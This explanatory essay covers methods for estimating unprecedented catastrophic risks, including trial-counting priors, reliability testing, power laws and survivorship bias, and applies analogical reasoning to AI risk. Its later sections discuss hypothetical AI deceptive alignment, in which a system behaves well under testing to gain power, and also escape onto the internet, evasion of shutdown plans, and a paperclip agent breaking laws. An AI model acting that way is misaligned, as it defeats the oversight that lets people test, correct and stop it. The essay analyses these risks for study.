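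Freitas-Groff's estimates for threatening inventions show a larger effect. Counting past inventions as nine kinds gave an estimate of 5%, and counting them as 81 separate inventions gave 0.6%. These are the results of Jeffreys' formula for nine and 81 trials. Changing from years to months increases the number of both past and future trials, so the effects cancel. But a new technology counts as one trial however past inventions are grouped, so regrouping them changes the estimate by a factor of eight.

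### Choosing the prior openly

In his report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Davidson estimated when researchers would build AGI, which he defines as software that can do almost any mental task as well and as cheaply as a person. Like a catastrophe without precedent, AGI had no past cases. He counted years from 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College founded the field of AI. By 2020 there had been 64 years without AGI, and Laplace's formula gave a 20% chance of it by 2036.

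He thought this was too high, because the formula starts by giving researchers a 50% chance of success in their first year. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed so quickly. He therefore replaced Laplace's prior with one that anyone using the method has to choose and defend. It has four inputs: the date when the count starts, the definition of a trial, the probability of the event on the first trial, and a number that sets how firmly the estimator holds that first probability. If the first-trial probability is 1/N and the firmness is *v*, the probability after *n* trials without the event is

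**1 / (N + n/v)**

Laplace's formula is the special case where N is 2 and *v* is 1. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) illustrates the effect of *v* with an estimate that starts at 1 in 100. After 100 failures, the estimate falls to 1 in 200 if *v* is 1, but only to 1 in 110 if *v* is 10.

The first-trial probability has the largest effect, and Davidson sets it with reference classes. In an example with made-up numbers, a quarter of comparable computer science problems are solved within 20 years. With *v* at 1, a first-trial probability of 1 in 61 gives the same 25% chance over 20 years. Working backwards from a fixed period also removes the problem with units, since shorter trials get a lower first-trial probability.

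For AGI he used four reference classes, including technologies that a scientific field was trying to build and famous conjectures in mathematics. From these he estimated a probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 per year, with 1 in 300 as his central figure, which gave a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. This rose to 8% when he defined a trial as a 1% increase in total research effort instead of a year, and to 15% when he used computing power, because both were growing fast and the coming years would contain many trials. His overall estimate was 8%, with anything from 1% to 18% plausible. He calls the arguments from his reference classes fairly weak and thinks reasonable people could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. He also deliberately left out how capable AI systems already were, though he accepts that many people would consider this the most important evidence.

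The formula shows how much 81 quiet years should change different opinions about nuclear attack. The table assumes that *v* is 1.

| Probability of an attack in the first year | Probability after 81 years without one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 83 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 91 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 181 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,081 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,081 |

People whose estimates in 1945 were far above 1 in 81 end up with similar estimates, even if they started far apart, while people who started far below it have hardly any reason to change their minds. A clean record of *n* trials can therefore rule out rates well above 1/*n*, but anyone who claims a rate far below 1/*n* must base that claim on something other than the record.

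One reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* on the forum LessWrong objected that a "first trial" isn't clearly defined and has no sensible probability. The objection has some force for nuclear war too, since the risk in 1946 was different from the risk in 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis. Davidson agrees that a constant chance per trial is unrealistic. He compared his method with models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. In those models, the chance of success per year was much lower at first, but after a few decades the results agreed within a factor of two. He concludes that the choice of inputs matters more than the assumption of a constant chance.

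### The limits of testing

Engineers can run tests instead of relying on the historical record for trials. This works well for moderate failure rates, but for very low ones, the 3/n bound requires too many tests to be practical.

In civil aviation, a common requirement is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this requirement is less extreme than it sounds. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one failure in 30 years, and the requirement applies to each of many critical systems on board. But to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one per billion hours, engineers would need three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

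*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) makes a similar calculation for software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such software fails about once in ten billion hours on average, so engineers would wait 1.14 million years to see one failure if they tested a single copy, or 114 years if they tested 10,000 copies. Tests of expensive aircraft systems rarely use more than ten copies. Even after seeing one failure, engineers would have only a very rough estimate of the rate.

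Software usually improves during testing because programmers fix each fault they find, so one shortcut is to measure the improvement and project it forward. Butler and Finelli tried this with published data on six programs. In one of them, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as programmers removed six faults. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aviation standard after they had removed 23 faults. But by then it would fail so seldom that finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years. For the other programs, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

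Faster testing helps only with some systems. If software receives one input a day and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, they can reproduce centuries of use in an afternoon, and the wait falls to about 16 months. Flight-control software receives ten or more inputs every second, so testing at the same speed would save little time.

Littlewood and Strigini apply Bayes' rule to the problem. Someone who has no prior knowledge of a system and has seen it run for *t* hours without failing should give it an even chance of running for another *t* hours. (Laplace's formula gives nearly the same answer when the future period is as long as the past one.) To give the system an even chance of running for a billion hours, they would first have to see it run for a billion hours without failing. Engineers do have prior knowledge, but then their conclusion depends almost entirely on it.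 In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, engineers could conclude after 1,000 hours of testing that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours only if they gave it about a 46% chance before the test.

A company's good record gives only limited assurance about its next system. If a company has built eight systems with a certain method and all of them met the standard, Laplace's formula gives a 10% chance that the ninth will not. Even that assumes that the ninth system resembles the others, and nobody has a good measure of similarity for software. Many faults are also too rare for tests to reveal. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running time. A manufacturer with thousands of customers will hear about such faults, but only after selling the product.

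Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found that their earlier main conclusion still held. Cheap computers had let engineers simulate much longer periods of operation, but engineers then had to ask whether the simulation was faithful and whether they could trust the program that marked the answers right or wrong. Littlewood and Strigini also rejected the idea, which others had attributed to them, that there is a fixed limit to the reliability anyone can demonstrate. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and the budget, and it may be quite high for a simple shutdown device that engineers can test cheaply.

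These results apply to more than software. Suppose an owner tells the mayor that the new machine has less than a one in a million chance per year of destroying the city. A record of successful operation could support this claim only after about three million machine-years, so the owner must be relying on an argument about how the machine works. The mayor should ask to see that argument.

### From small events to large ones

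Another way to get more data is to count smaller events of the same kind and extend the curve to larger ones. The usual choice of curve is a Pareto distribution, also called a power law. Above some minimum size *m*, the probability that an event is larger than *x* is

**P(size > x) = (m / x)^α**

The number α determines how quickly large events become rare. If α is 2, events ten times as large are 100 times as rare. If α is 0.5, they are only about three times as rare, and the tail of the distribution is called heavy. When α is 1 or less, the average size is mathematically infinite, because the rare huge events outweigh all the others combined.

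Asteroids are the most favourable case. The energy of impacts follows a power law fairly closely over many orders of magnitude, and impacts become roughly five times as rare when the asteroid's diameter doubles. For large asteroids, astronomers can also use evidence other than the curve, because they can see the asteroids through telescopes, calculate their orbits and count old craters on the Moon. Large asteroids hit the Earth for the same reasons as small ones, so there is no obvious size at which the pattern should break.

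Accidents in nuclear energy fit a curve less well. In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) collected 174 accidents from 1946 to 2014, at sites ranging from uranium mines to power stations, and estimated each one's cost in dollars. The 2011 Fukushima disaster accounted for nearly 60% of the total cost. For accidents after 1980 that cost more than $20 million, they estimated α at about 0.55, so an accident ten times as costly was only about three and a half times as rare.

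With such a heavy tail, the expected loss depends mainly on the largest accident the estimator considers possible, and nothing in the record shows where the limit is. Wheatley and colleagues' model gives an average loss of about $1.5 billion a year if nothing worse than Fukushima can happen, and about $5.5 billion if an accident ten times as costly is possible.

They also looked at how much radiation the accidents released, using a scale on which each step means ten times as much. Accidents between 2 and 5 on this scale followed a power law. The four largest, at Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, Fukushima and Kyshtym in the Soviet Union, all lay between 7 and 8, far above the extended curve, and there were none between 5 and 7. Wheatley and colleagues call such outliers "dragon-kings". They suggest that beyond a certain point an accident becomes uncontrollable, as one failure sets off others.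 If so, a curve fitted only to the smaller releases would have badly underestimated the risk of a large one. The evidence is only suggestive, because the statistical test used just 15 accidents, four of which were the outliers. The evidence for a separate group was even weaker for financial damage.

Having fewer small accidents doesn't guarantee having fewer large ones. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, the nuclear industry introduced better simulators and new emergency procedures. The median cost of the accidents in the data fell from $283 million to $77 million, but the tail of the cost distribution became heavier. Better safety measures may have prevented moderate accidents but not the worst ones. Operators may also have reported more small incidents, which could explain part of the change.

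War deaths lead to a very different result. Vasco Grilo (2024), in *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, used estimates of the share of the world's population killed in conflicts each year from 1400 to 2000. In the worst year it was about 1%, so extinction would require a year 100 times as deadly. He first fitted 111 types of curve to the deadliest tenth of the years. The median estimate of the yearly chance of extinction was zero, but the highest 5% of estimates were around 5% or more. He rejected these high estimates because humanity would almost certainly not have survived the six centuries in the data if the risk had been 5% every year.

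He then used only Pareto curves and varied how much of the tail he included.

| Years used for the fit | Yearly chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| The deadliest 48% | About 1 in 8,000 |
| The deadliest 22% | About 1 in 100,000 |
| The 32 deadliest years | About 1 in 100 billion |

Every row uses the same data and type of curve, but the results differ by a factor of more than ten million. The first row's result is close to an earlier estimate by Stephen Clare, who fitted a Pareto curve to a different set of war data and got a 0.95% chance of extinction from war between 2023 and 2099. Grilo prefers the last row because he thinks the deadliest years should be the best guide to even deadlier ones, and he considers 32 years a large enough sample.

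That sample may be much smaller than it looks, because the 32 deadliest years may largely belong to one war. The highest values in his data come from the first half of the seventeenth century, the period of the Thirty Years' War. Those values also depend on a correction for missing records. Peter Brecke, who compiled the data, guessed that his records include only 3–5% of the deaths in 1400 and 10% or more by the 1700s, and he warned that this was little better than a wild guess. Grilo therefore multiplied the recorded deaths from the Thirty Years' War by about twelve. Without the correction, the deadliest years are those of the two world wars. The steep drop at the end of the tail, which produces the figure of 1 in 100 billion, thus depends heavily on a guess about the seventeenth century.

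Even with perfect records, the largest events may have different causes from the smaller ones. Grilo's data include no nuclear war and no attack with an engineered disease. Armies of the past needed more soldiers, food and time to kill more people, and they usually stopped when one side surrendered. Neither limit applies to a disease that spreads by itself. Grilo replies that weapons also improved between 1400 and 2000, yet the data still suggest an extremely low risk. He adds that the unseen part of the curve could turn out steeper as well as flatter. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, points out that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill almost everyone in all the different environments where people live, which is some reason to expect a steeper curve. Data on deaths from past wars cannot show which of these arguments is stronger.

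It can be hard even to tell whether a power law is the right curve. *Rah Power Laws*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes Michael Stumpf and Mason Porter's complaint in *Science* that the "overwhelming majority" of reported power laws they discuss had failed statistical tests. Several kinds of curve can fit the observed events almost equally well but give very different estimates for events 100 times larger. Extrapolation is safest when it stays close to the observed sizes and the same process produces events of every size.

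### Records kept by survivors

*Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years, which is the longest record available for estimating the risk of human extinction. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses this record to estimate an upper limit on the risk from natural causes, including asteroids, supervolcanoes and dangers that nobody has identified. It concludes that the yearly chance of natural extinction is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000.

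These figures come from the same reasoning as 3/n, with different levels of confidence. A species with a 1 in 87,000 chance of extinction each year has about a 10% chance of lasting 200,000 years, and at 1 in 14,000 a year that falls to less than one in a million. The genus *Homo*, which includes earlier human species, has a longer record, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use it to get a tighter upper bound of 1 in 870,000 a year.

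Any people who look back on the history of their species will find that it survived, no matter how dangerous that history was. *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), by Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, argues that this observation selection effect makes Earth's past look safer than it was. Suppose a catastrophe had a 50% chance of happening, and our ancestors would have had a 10% chance of surviving it. In half of all possible histories there is no catastrophe, and in another 5% there is one that our ancestors survive. Observers therefore exist in 55% of the histories, and only one in eleven of those contains the catastrophe. Observers who used this share to estimate the danger would get 9% instead of 50%. The deadlier the catastrophe, the larger the error. The paper calls the missing part of the record an "anthropic shadow" and warns that it could hide the true rate of large impacts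 and eruptions.

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas argues that the historical record does not mislead us in this way. Bayes' rule can illustrate the case against the shadow by comparing the dangerous world above with a safer one, where the catastrophe had only a 1% chance of happening. We observe that we exist and that our past contains no such catastrophe. This observation had a 50% probability in the dangerous world and a 99% probability in the safer one, so the likelihood ratio is about 2 in favour of the safer world. If we instead take our existence for granted and consider only what observers would find in their past, the probabilities become 91% and almost 100%. The ratio falls to 1.1, which makes the clean record very weak evidence for the safer world.

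The disagreement is therefore about whether our own existence counts as evidence. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner facing a firing squad of fifty marksmen who all miss. The prisoner would not have lived to observe a different result, but still has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose. By the same logic, humanity's survival for 200,000 years is evidence that the dangers were small. The logic is less clear if the universe contains many planets with life. Some observers would then find no catastrophe in their past even if most planets were very dangerous, and philosophers disagree about what any one of those observers should conclude.

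Some evidence isn't subject to this dispute because it would exist whether or not humans had survived. The Moon's craters are one example, and they are relevant because the Moon passes through the same region of space as the Earth. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think survivorship bias is unlikely to affect their bounds, which they find consistent with the extinction rates of other mammals and with how long other human-like species typically lasted.

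Selection also matters less when a catastrophe leaves most people alive. A single nuclear attack would leave billions of witnesses, so selection can hardly explain why there has been none since 1945. Selection could matter for a nuclear war that killed everyone, but even if our survival counts fully as evidence, it is weak evidence about that risk. *Homo sapiens* has existed about 2,500 times as long as nuclear weapons, so the upper bound on the yearly risk of extinction is about 2,500 times as high when it is based only on the years since nuclear weapons were invented.

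## Arguing from engineering failures by analogy

When the record contains no catastrophe and no reference class fits well, an estimator may know of one case that seems to work the same way. An engineer might warn the mayor that the new machine is like a rocket on its first flight. Nobody can test a whole rocket in real flight conditions without launching it, so some design errors appear only after launch. Similarly, nobody can run the machine at full power without switching it on.

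This is an argument by *analogy*, with the rocket as the source (the known case) and the machine as the target (the case in question). The engineer has only one source, so it is useful to the mayor only if rockets fail for a reason that also applies to the machine. By contrast, an insurer who knows what share of a town's houses burned down last year can set a price without knowing how the fires started.

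### Similarities and causes

One good similarity can support an argument by analogy better than a long list of similarities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes an example of each. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might support life because, like the Earth, they orbit the Sun, receive its light and turn on an axis, and several have moons. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing drugs for muscle spasms when one made the tails of mice curve into an S shape, an effect previously known only from morphine. He guessed that the new drug would also relieve pain, as morphine does, and tests on animals and then on people confirmed this.

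Reid cited more similarities, but he had no reason to think that moons or rotation cause life. Schaumann could reasonably suspect that the curved tail and the pain relief came from the same action of the drug.

In 1921, the economist John Maynard Keynes named the parts of such an argument. The *positive analogy* is the known similarities, and the *negative analogy* is the known differences. The *neutral analogy* is the features of the source that the target may or may not have, and the conclusion is always about one of these. The positive analogy includes the fact that the rocket and the mayor's machine are both new designs that nobody can fully test before use. The negative analogy includes the fact that operators can walk up to the machine and switch it off. Serious design errors that escaped every test are in the neutral analogy, because the mayor doesn't yet know whether the machine has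 any.

The philosopher Mary Hesse later distinguished two kinds of relation. *Horizontal* relations are the similarities and differences between source and target. *Vertical* relations connect features within one case, such as the link between incomplete testing and failure in a rocket. Reid's argument had strong horizontal relations but weak vertical ones.

Paul Bartha, the philosopher who wrote the encyclopedia entry, has proposed a test based on the vertical relations. Anyone who uses an analogy must state how the shared features led to the outcome in the source, then check whether anything known about the target would prevent the same process there. Such requirements are needed because, as *Analogical reasoning as an inference scheme* explains, two things can share many properties without this supporting the claim that they share any particular further one.

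A difference between two cases counts against an analogy only if it affects the process that leads to the failure. In 1932, for example, the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable after a woman fell ill from ginger beer with a dead snail in the bottle, because she had no chance to inspect the contents. A court later applied the principle to an engineering firm whose careless repair made a lift collapse. A lift has almost nothing in common with ginger beer, but the passengers could not inspect the lift either. The principle did not cover a workman hurt by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine it and knew about the defects.

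Bartha's test helps people find the point they disagree about, but it doesn't resolve the disagreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nobody has found an acceptable general rule for valid analogies. Whether a mechanism carries over from one case to the other depends on facts about both.

### Putting a number on an analogy

An estimator can express doubt about an analogy as a probability. Let S be the claim that the target shares the source's failure mechanism. The probability of failure is then

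**P(failure) = P(S) × P(failure | S) + P(not S) × P(failure | not S)**

where the vertical bar means "given that".

For the mayor's machine, S is the claim that some serious errors cannot show up until the machine runs at full power. We assume that 40% of new rockets fail on their first flight, and that the machine would fail equally often if S is true. If S is false, we assume it would fail 1% of the time, because tests would have caught nearly all the errors. We invented both percentages for illustration. The last column of the table replaces the 40% with 1 in 9, NASA's later figure for the chance of a catastrophe on each of the first nine Shuttle missions.

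| P(S) | P(failure) if the source fails 40% of the time | P(failure) if the source fails 1 time in 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.9% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 12.7% | 4.0% |
| 0.5 | 20.5% | 6.1% |
| 0.7 | 28.3% | 8.1% |
| 0.9 | 36.1% | 10.1% |

The engineer and the machine's owner could settle most of the disagreement between the two columns by looking at launch records, but those records don't give them P(S). If both accept the 40% but the engineer puts P(S) at 0.9 and the owner puts it at 0.1, they get 36% and 5%. Arguing about rockets would not bring these estimates closer, because they disagree about the machine.

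The formula also corrects two common mistakes. An owner who rejects the analogy completely is left with a 1% risk, and has to defend that figure on other grounds because rockets have no bearing on it. Doubting the analogy is not enough reason to ignore it, because with a 40% failure rate, even a one-in-ten chance that the mechanism carries over puts the risk at 4% or more.

The mayor can use Bayes' rule to update P(S) on evidence about the mechanism. Suppose the owner builds a test rig that seems to reproduce full-power conditions, and the mayor thinks such a rig is four times as likely if S is false as if S is true. If P(S) was 0.5, it falls to 0.2, and the risk of failure falls from 20.5% to 8.8%. This applies Bartha's test numerically, since the rig is evidence about whether the process that makes rockets fail also operates in the machine.

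Even if the machine shares the mechanism, it might fail at a different rate, for example because it has fewer parts or more barriers. The analogy also assumes that any failure would be a catastrophe, but a rocket that fails usually destroys only itself and its cargo. If 1 in 100 failures of the machine would destroy the city, a 20.5% chance of failure means a chance of about 0.2% that the city is destroyed.

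### Several analogies with one assumption

The engineer might add that the machine also resembles a new submarine and a new reactor. How much these extra analogies strengthen the argument depends on whether one analogy could be wrong while the others hold.

Suppose each of three analogies has a 45% chance of holding. If they are independent, the chance that at least one holds is 1 − 0.55³, or about 83%. But all three may assume that nobody can fully test the machine before using it. Suppose this assumption has a 50% chance of being true, and each analogy holds 90% of the time if it is true and never if it is false. Each analogy still has a 45% chance of holding, but the chance that at least one holds is now just under 50%. The second and third analogies add only about five percentage points. If the owner shows that the machine can be fully tested, all three fail.

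*Analysis of key AI analogies* compares seven analogies for AI, including electricity and nuclear fission, and warns that relying on a single one can lead to blind spots and overconfidence. A second analogy can reveal a mechanism that the first one missed, but it adds little if it repeats the same mechanism in a different setting.

### Space probes, reactors and computer security

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence, an AI better than humans at almost every mental task, will kill everyone if anyone builds it with methods like today's. They use engineering analogies to argue that such a system would be hard to *align*. The book's online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 10*, describes alignment as getting useful work from a superintelligence reliably and without causing a catastrophe.

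Their clearest comparison is to space probes. Steven Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that engineers can only approximate the conditions on Mars until a craft enters its atmosphere. A mistake in the approximation can destroy the craft, as seems to have happened to the Mars Polar Lander. Such failures happen because tests differ from the real conditions and nobody can go back to fix the error.

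Yudkowsky and Soares see the same two parts in AI. An AI is at first too weak to kill everyone or to stop its makers from changing its goals, but after a certain point it could do both. They write that "ideas and theories can only be tested before the gap", but those ideas must work on the first attempt after it. They expect that people could solve alignment by trial and error if they survived their mistakes, as the pioneers of flight did as a group. Their argument depends more on whether a serious error would be final than on how difficult alignment is.

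Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, points out two differences that make AI look more dangerous than space probes. A space agency that loses a probe can spend more money and try again. It also knows the physics of its spacecraft well, while AI companies have only a rough idea of how to give a system a particular goal.

A more serious difference instead favors AI developers. They can build a series of systems, each slightly more capable than the last, and study the failures of the weaker ones. They can also watch a running system and shut it down. If the last harmless system closely resembles the first dangerous one, tests on the harmless one come close to the real conditions, which removes much of the gap between testing and use that leads to failure. A critic can accept that there will be a first critical attempt and still expect engineers to learn most of what they need from earlier failures.

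Adler discusses the reply that a plan to detect a misaligned AI early and turn it off must itself work the first time it matters. He is "a little torn" about this argument, and he has reason to be, since many safety systems have to work in their first real emergency. A reactor's emergency cooling pumps may never have faced a broken pipe, but engineers can run them beforehand and learn a good deal about whether they will start. The reply is strong only if tests of the shutdown plan would be uninformative, for instance because a superintelligence could recognise a test or find ways around the plan that no weaker system would find.

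Nuclear reactors show how a fault can grow too fast for anyone to stop. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. If each generation of splits causes 1.01 times as many in the next, the reaction is about 21,000 times as strong after 1,000 generations, whereas at 0.99 times it has almost died out. A small error near the threshold can therefore have an enormous effect. Yudkowsky and Soares warn of an AI that escapes onto the internet and improves itself, where each improvement could help with the next.

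They argue that AI is the harder case because nuclear scientists know the exact multiplication rate at which a reaction runs out of control. According to Adler, nobody knows the corresponding threshold for AI, and the book dismisses existing ideas about it as "folk theories". One example is Elon Musk's suggestion that an AI designed to seek the truth would spare humans because they are interesting.

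But the same lack of knowledge weakens the analogy. Physicists can calculate when a chain reaction will grow because they have measured what neutrons do. No comparable measurement shows that each improvement in an AI would make the next one easier by enough to keep the process going. Improvements might get harder to find, or have to wait for new computer chips and slow experiments.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply to doubts of this kind by separating "easy calls" from "hard calls". They claim to know the end point, but not when or how someone will build a superintelligence or how it would defeat humanity, because small changes could alter those answers. They compare this to predicting that an ice cube will melt in a cup of water, which anyone can do without following its molecules. The vertical relation in this analogy is unusually well understood, since people have seen countless ice cubes melt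 and physics explains why they do. The book's claim about superintelligence has no such record, so it needs a theory as reliable as the physics of heat before its end point is an equally easy call.

In **computer security**, a system also has to withstand an opponent. An ordinary user may never enter the rare input that makes a program fail, but an attacker looks for it, so a program can pass years of normal use and still be unsafe. The comparison applies to AI if a system with the wrong goals would search for weaknesses in the controls around it. The main difference is that software companies usually repair a weakness after someone exploits it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this remedy would not be available for a superintelligence, because one that broke out could not be recalled.

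All three comparisons thus depend on the assumption that the first serious error would be irreversible. Together they support the argument somewhat better than one alone, because the reactor comparison adds that failures can unfold quickly and the attacker comparison adds that flaws can be searched for deliberately. But showing that developers could recover from an early failure would answer all three.

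None of these comparisons leads directly to extinction, since probes fail and computers get hacked without killing everyone. Adler breaks the book's conclusion down into three claims: a superintelligence would end up with goals its makers didn't intend, it would achieve those goals best without humans, and it would be able to kill everyone. The engineering cases mainly support the idea that its makers would fail to control its goals at the first attempt. If each claim has an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true is about 51%. Yudkowsky and Soares are much more confident than that, and their additional confidence has to come from their arguments about goals and power. Adler isn't certain that they are right, but he thinks even a 1–2% chance of extinction would be far too high.

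### Electricity and nuclear power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a very different conclusion in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity, the internet and other technologies that changed society greatly, but over decades and under human control.

Electricity spread slowly because factory owners had to rearrange whole buildings around production lines, train workers differently and change how they organised the work. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, electric generators had little visible effect on productivity. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to meet similar obstacles. A new method can appear suddenly, but people need time to turn it into products, and organisations need even longer to change how they operate.

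Learning through use is the mechanism that matters for safety. Organisations first try a technology on tasks where mistakes do little harm, and give it more important work only after it has proved reliable. Self-driving cars improved this way for more than two decades, with the danger of accidents limiting each stage. Narayanan and Kapoor add that companies with weak safety practices tended to lose to competitors. The self-driving car company Cruise had a worse safety record than its competitor Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind.

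They apply this to a well-known thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips takes over the world's resources to make as many as possible. They argue that long before anyone gave such a system that much power, someone would have asked a simpler one to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it.

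Learning through use works only if failures appear early, people can tell what caused them, and enough of society survives to make changes. Narayanan and Kapoor give examples where some of these conditions were missing. Social media companies have been slow to fix the harms that people attribute to their recommendation systems, partly because researchers still disagree about what those systems cause. The cause of a car crash is usually much clearer, but even car manufacturers did not treat safety as their responsibility in the industry's early decades.

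A medical example supports both sides. Epic, a software company, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do after they suspect an infection. The tool's failure exposed an error that testing had missed, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. The failure also shows how badly a test can misrepresent real conditions, which is half of the mechanism in the comparison with space probes.

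The strongest objection to the analogy is that an advanced AI might behave well during tests and early use because this helps it gain power, which researchers call *deceptive alignment*. An electric generator has no such motive, so years of safe operation are good evidence about its future. If an AI can deceive its testers, its record on unimportant tasks may be poor evidence of what it will do with important ones. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading AI models have already shown some deceptive behaviour, but they consider it an engineering problem. They argue that testers can examine the inside of a system, use other AI systems to detect deception, and add safeguards that don't depend on the system's good behaviour. This reply is persuasive when testers understand a system better than it understands their tests, but Yudkowsky and Soares are worried about systems for which this is no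 longer true.

*AI is not normal technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong to infer that AI is continuous with earlier technologies from the claim that its effects arrive gradually. The effects might be gradual at first and then speed up.

Narayanan and Kapoor answered their critics later in 2025 in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They say that many limits on AI lie outside the system, in laws, institutions and the time experiments take, so an AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. They also distinguish *deployment*, when a feature becomes available, from *diffusion*, when people change what they do because of it. For example, almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on a given day. In a footnote they admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves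 recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better ones without much human help.

The guide also explains that Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments about the economy and about safety are largely separate, so a reader can accept one set without the other. This limits what the history of electricity can show about catastrophe, because the slow reorganisation of factories is a reason to expect slow economic change, but a system that escaped from its developer's computers would not depend on such reorganisation. Narayanan and Kapoor count such an escape as a misalignment risk. To contain it, they rely mainly on defences outside the system, such as better cybersecurity, and separate evidence is needed that those defences would work.

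Narayanan and Kapoor reject the common comparison between AI and nuclear weapons, except for military AI, which they leave out of their analysis. For accidents with civilian AI, they prefer the comparison with nuclear power. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but had no equivalent race to build reactors, because a reactor accident mostly harms the country that allowed it. Public opposition then held the industry back. Yudkowsky and Soares use reactors to show how quickly a fault can grow, while Narayanan and Kapoor use them to show how governments and voters respond to local danger. Both can be right about reactors. But a government's strong incentive to prevent accidents within its borders protects the rest of the world less if an accident could spread everywhere.

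Narayanan and Kapoor do not estimate the probability of catastrophic misalignment, but the formula shows how far a reassuring analogy can lower such an estimate. Suppose someone is 90% sure that people would correct AI safely through use, and puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 if they would and 20% if they would not. These invented numbers give a total chance of about 2%. Almost all of it comes from the 10% chance that the analogy fails, so more reassuring facts about electricity would hardly reduce the total.

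### The warning before Challenger

In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price compares warnings about AI with the warnings engineers gave before the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger. He is interested in how much evidence a warning needs before people should act on it.

Roger Boisjoly and his colleagues worked for Thiokol, the company that supplied the rubber-like O-ring seals in the Shuttle's boosters. Six months before the accident, Boisjoly warned his managers in a memo that a failure of the seals could kill people. The day before the launch in January 1986, temperatures were forecast to fall below freezing, and the engineers argued for hours that flying was too dangerous. Thiokol's managers at first agreed and recommended a delay. NASA officials objected, one of them saying he was "appalled", and the managers then overruled their engineers. The cold seals failed, and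 all seven crew members died.

Price's principle is that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it has to be before people should take it seriously. He borrows an example from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms treat many cases of chest pain as possible heart attacks, and accept a high rate of false alarms because missing a heart attack could be fatal. Criminal courts accept that some guilty people will go free, because convicting an innocent person is so serious.

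How likely a disaster must be to justify a precaution depends on how much damage it would do. Suppose that inspecting the mayor's machine would cost £1 million and would certainly prevent a disaster. If the disaster would cost £100 billion, the inspection is worthwhile whenever the probability of disaster is above 1 in 100,000. If the worst possible outcome is a fire costing £10 million, the probability has to be above 1 in 10. The same evidence about the machine could therefore justify an inspection in the first case but not in the second.

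Price's argument requires AI to pose the same kind of decision as Challenger, one in which ignoring a correct warning does far more harm than acting on a false one. An argument about probability would instead need Challenger's failure mechanism to apply to AI, and it doesn't, because Challenger's rubber seals failed and AI has none. The number of possible deaths doesn't affect whether AI will fail, but it is central to Price's argument. The Challenger disaster killed seven people, while an existential catastrophe could kill eight billion, which makes his conclusion stronger.

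The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes using an analogy to show that an idea has some degree of probability from using it to show only that the idea deserves further investigation. Charles Darwin did the second when he compared natural selection with the breeding of farm animals. By his own account, the comparison made his hypothesis only very slightly probable, but that was enough to justify testing it against the facts.

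Price lists other differences that do weaken the comparison. Boisjoly's team had designed the part they were worried about and were warning about a launch the next morning. The scientists who warn about AI are worried about systems that don't exist yet, and other leading scientists disagree with them. NASA and Thiokol had procedures for hearing safety warnings, though these failed, while AI had no comparable institutions when Price was writing. He concludes that other influential bodies should take on some of the responsibility, and criticises *Nature* for an editorial that dismissed talk of existential risk as fearmongering.

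Price also uses commercial aviation to suggest a standard for acceptable risk. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, there is about one serious accident per 10 million flights. He treats this rate as a very rough upper limit on the risk people should accept from an AI that could wipe out humanity. The rate is a safety target and doesn't estimate how safe any actual system is.

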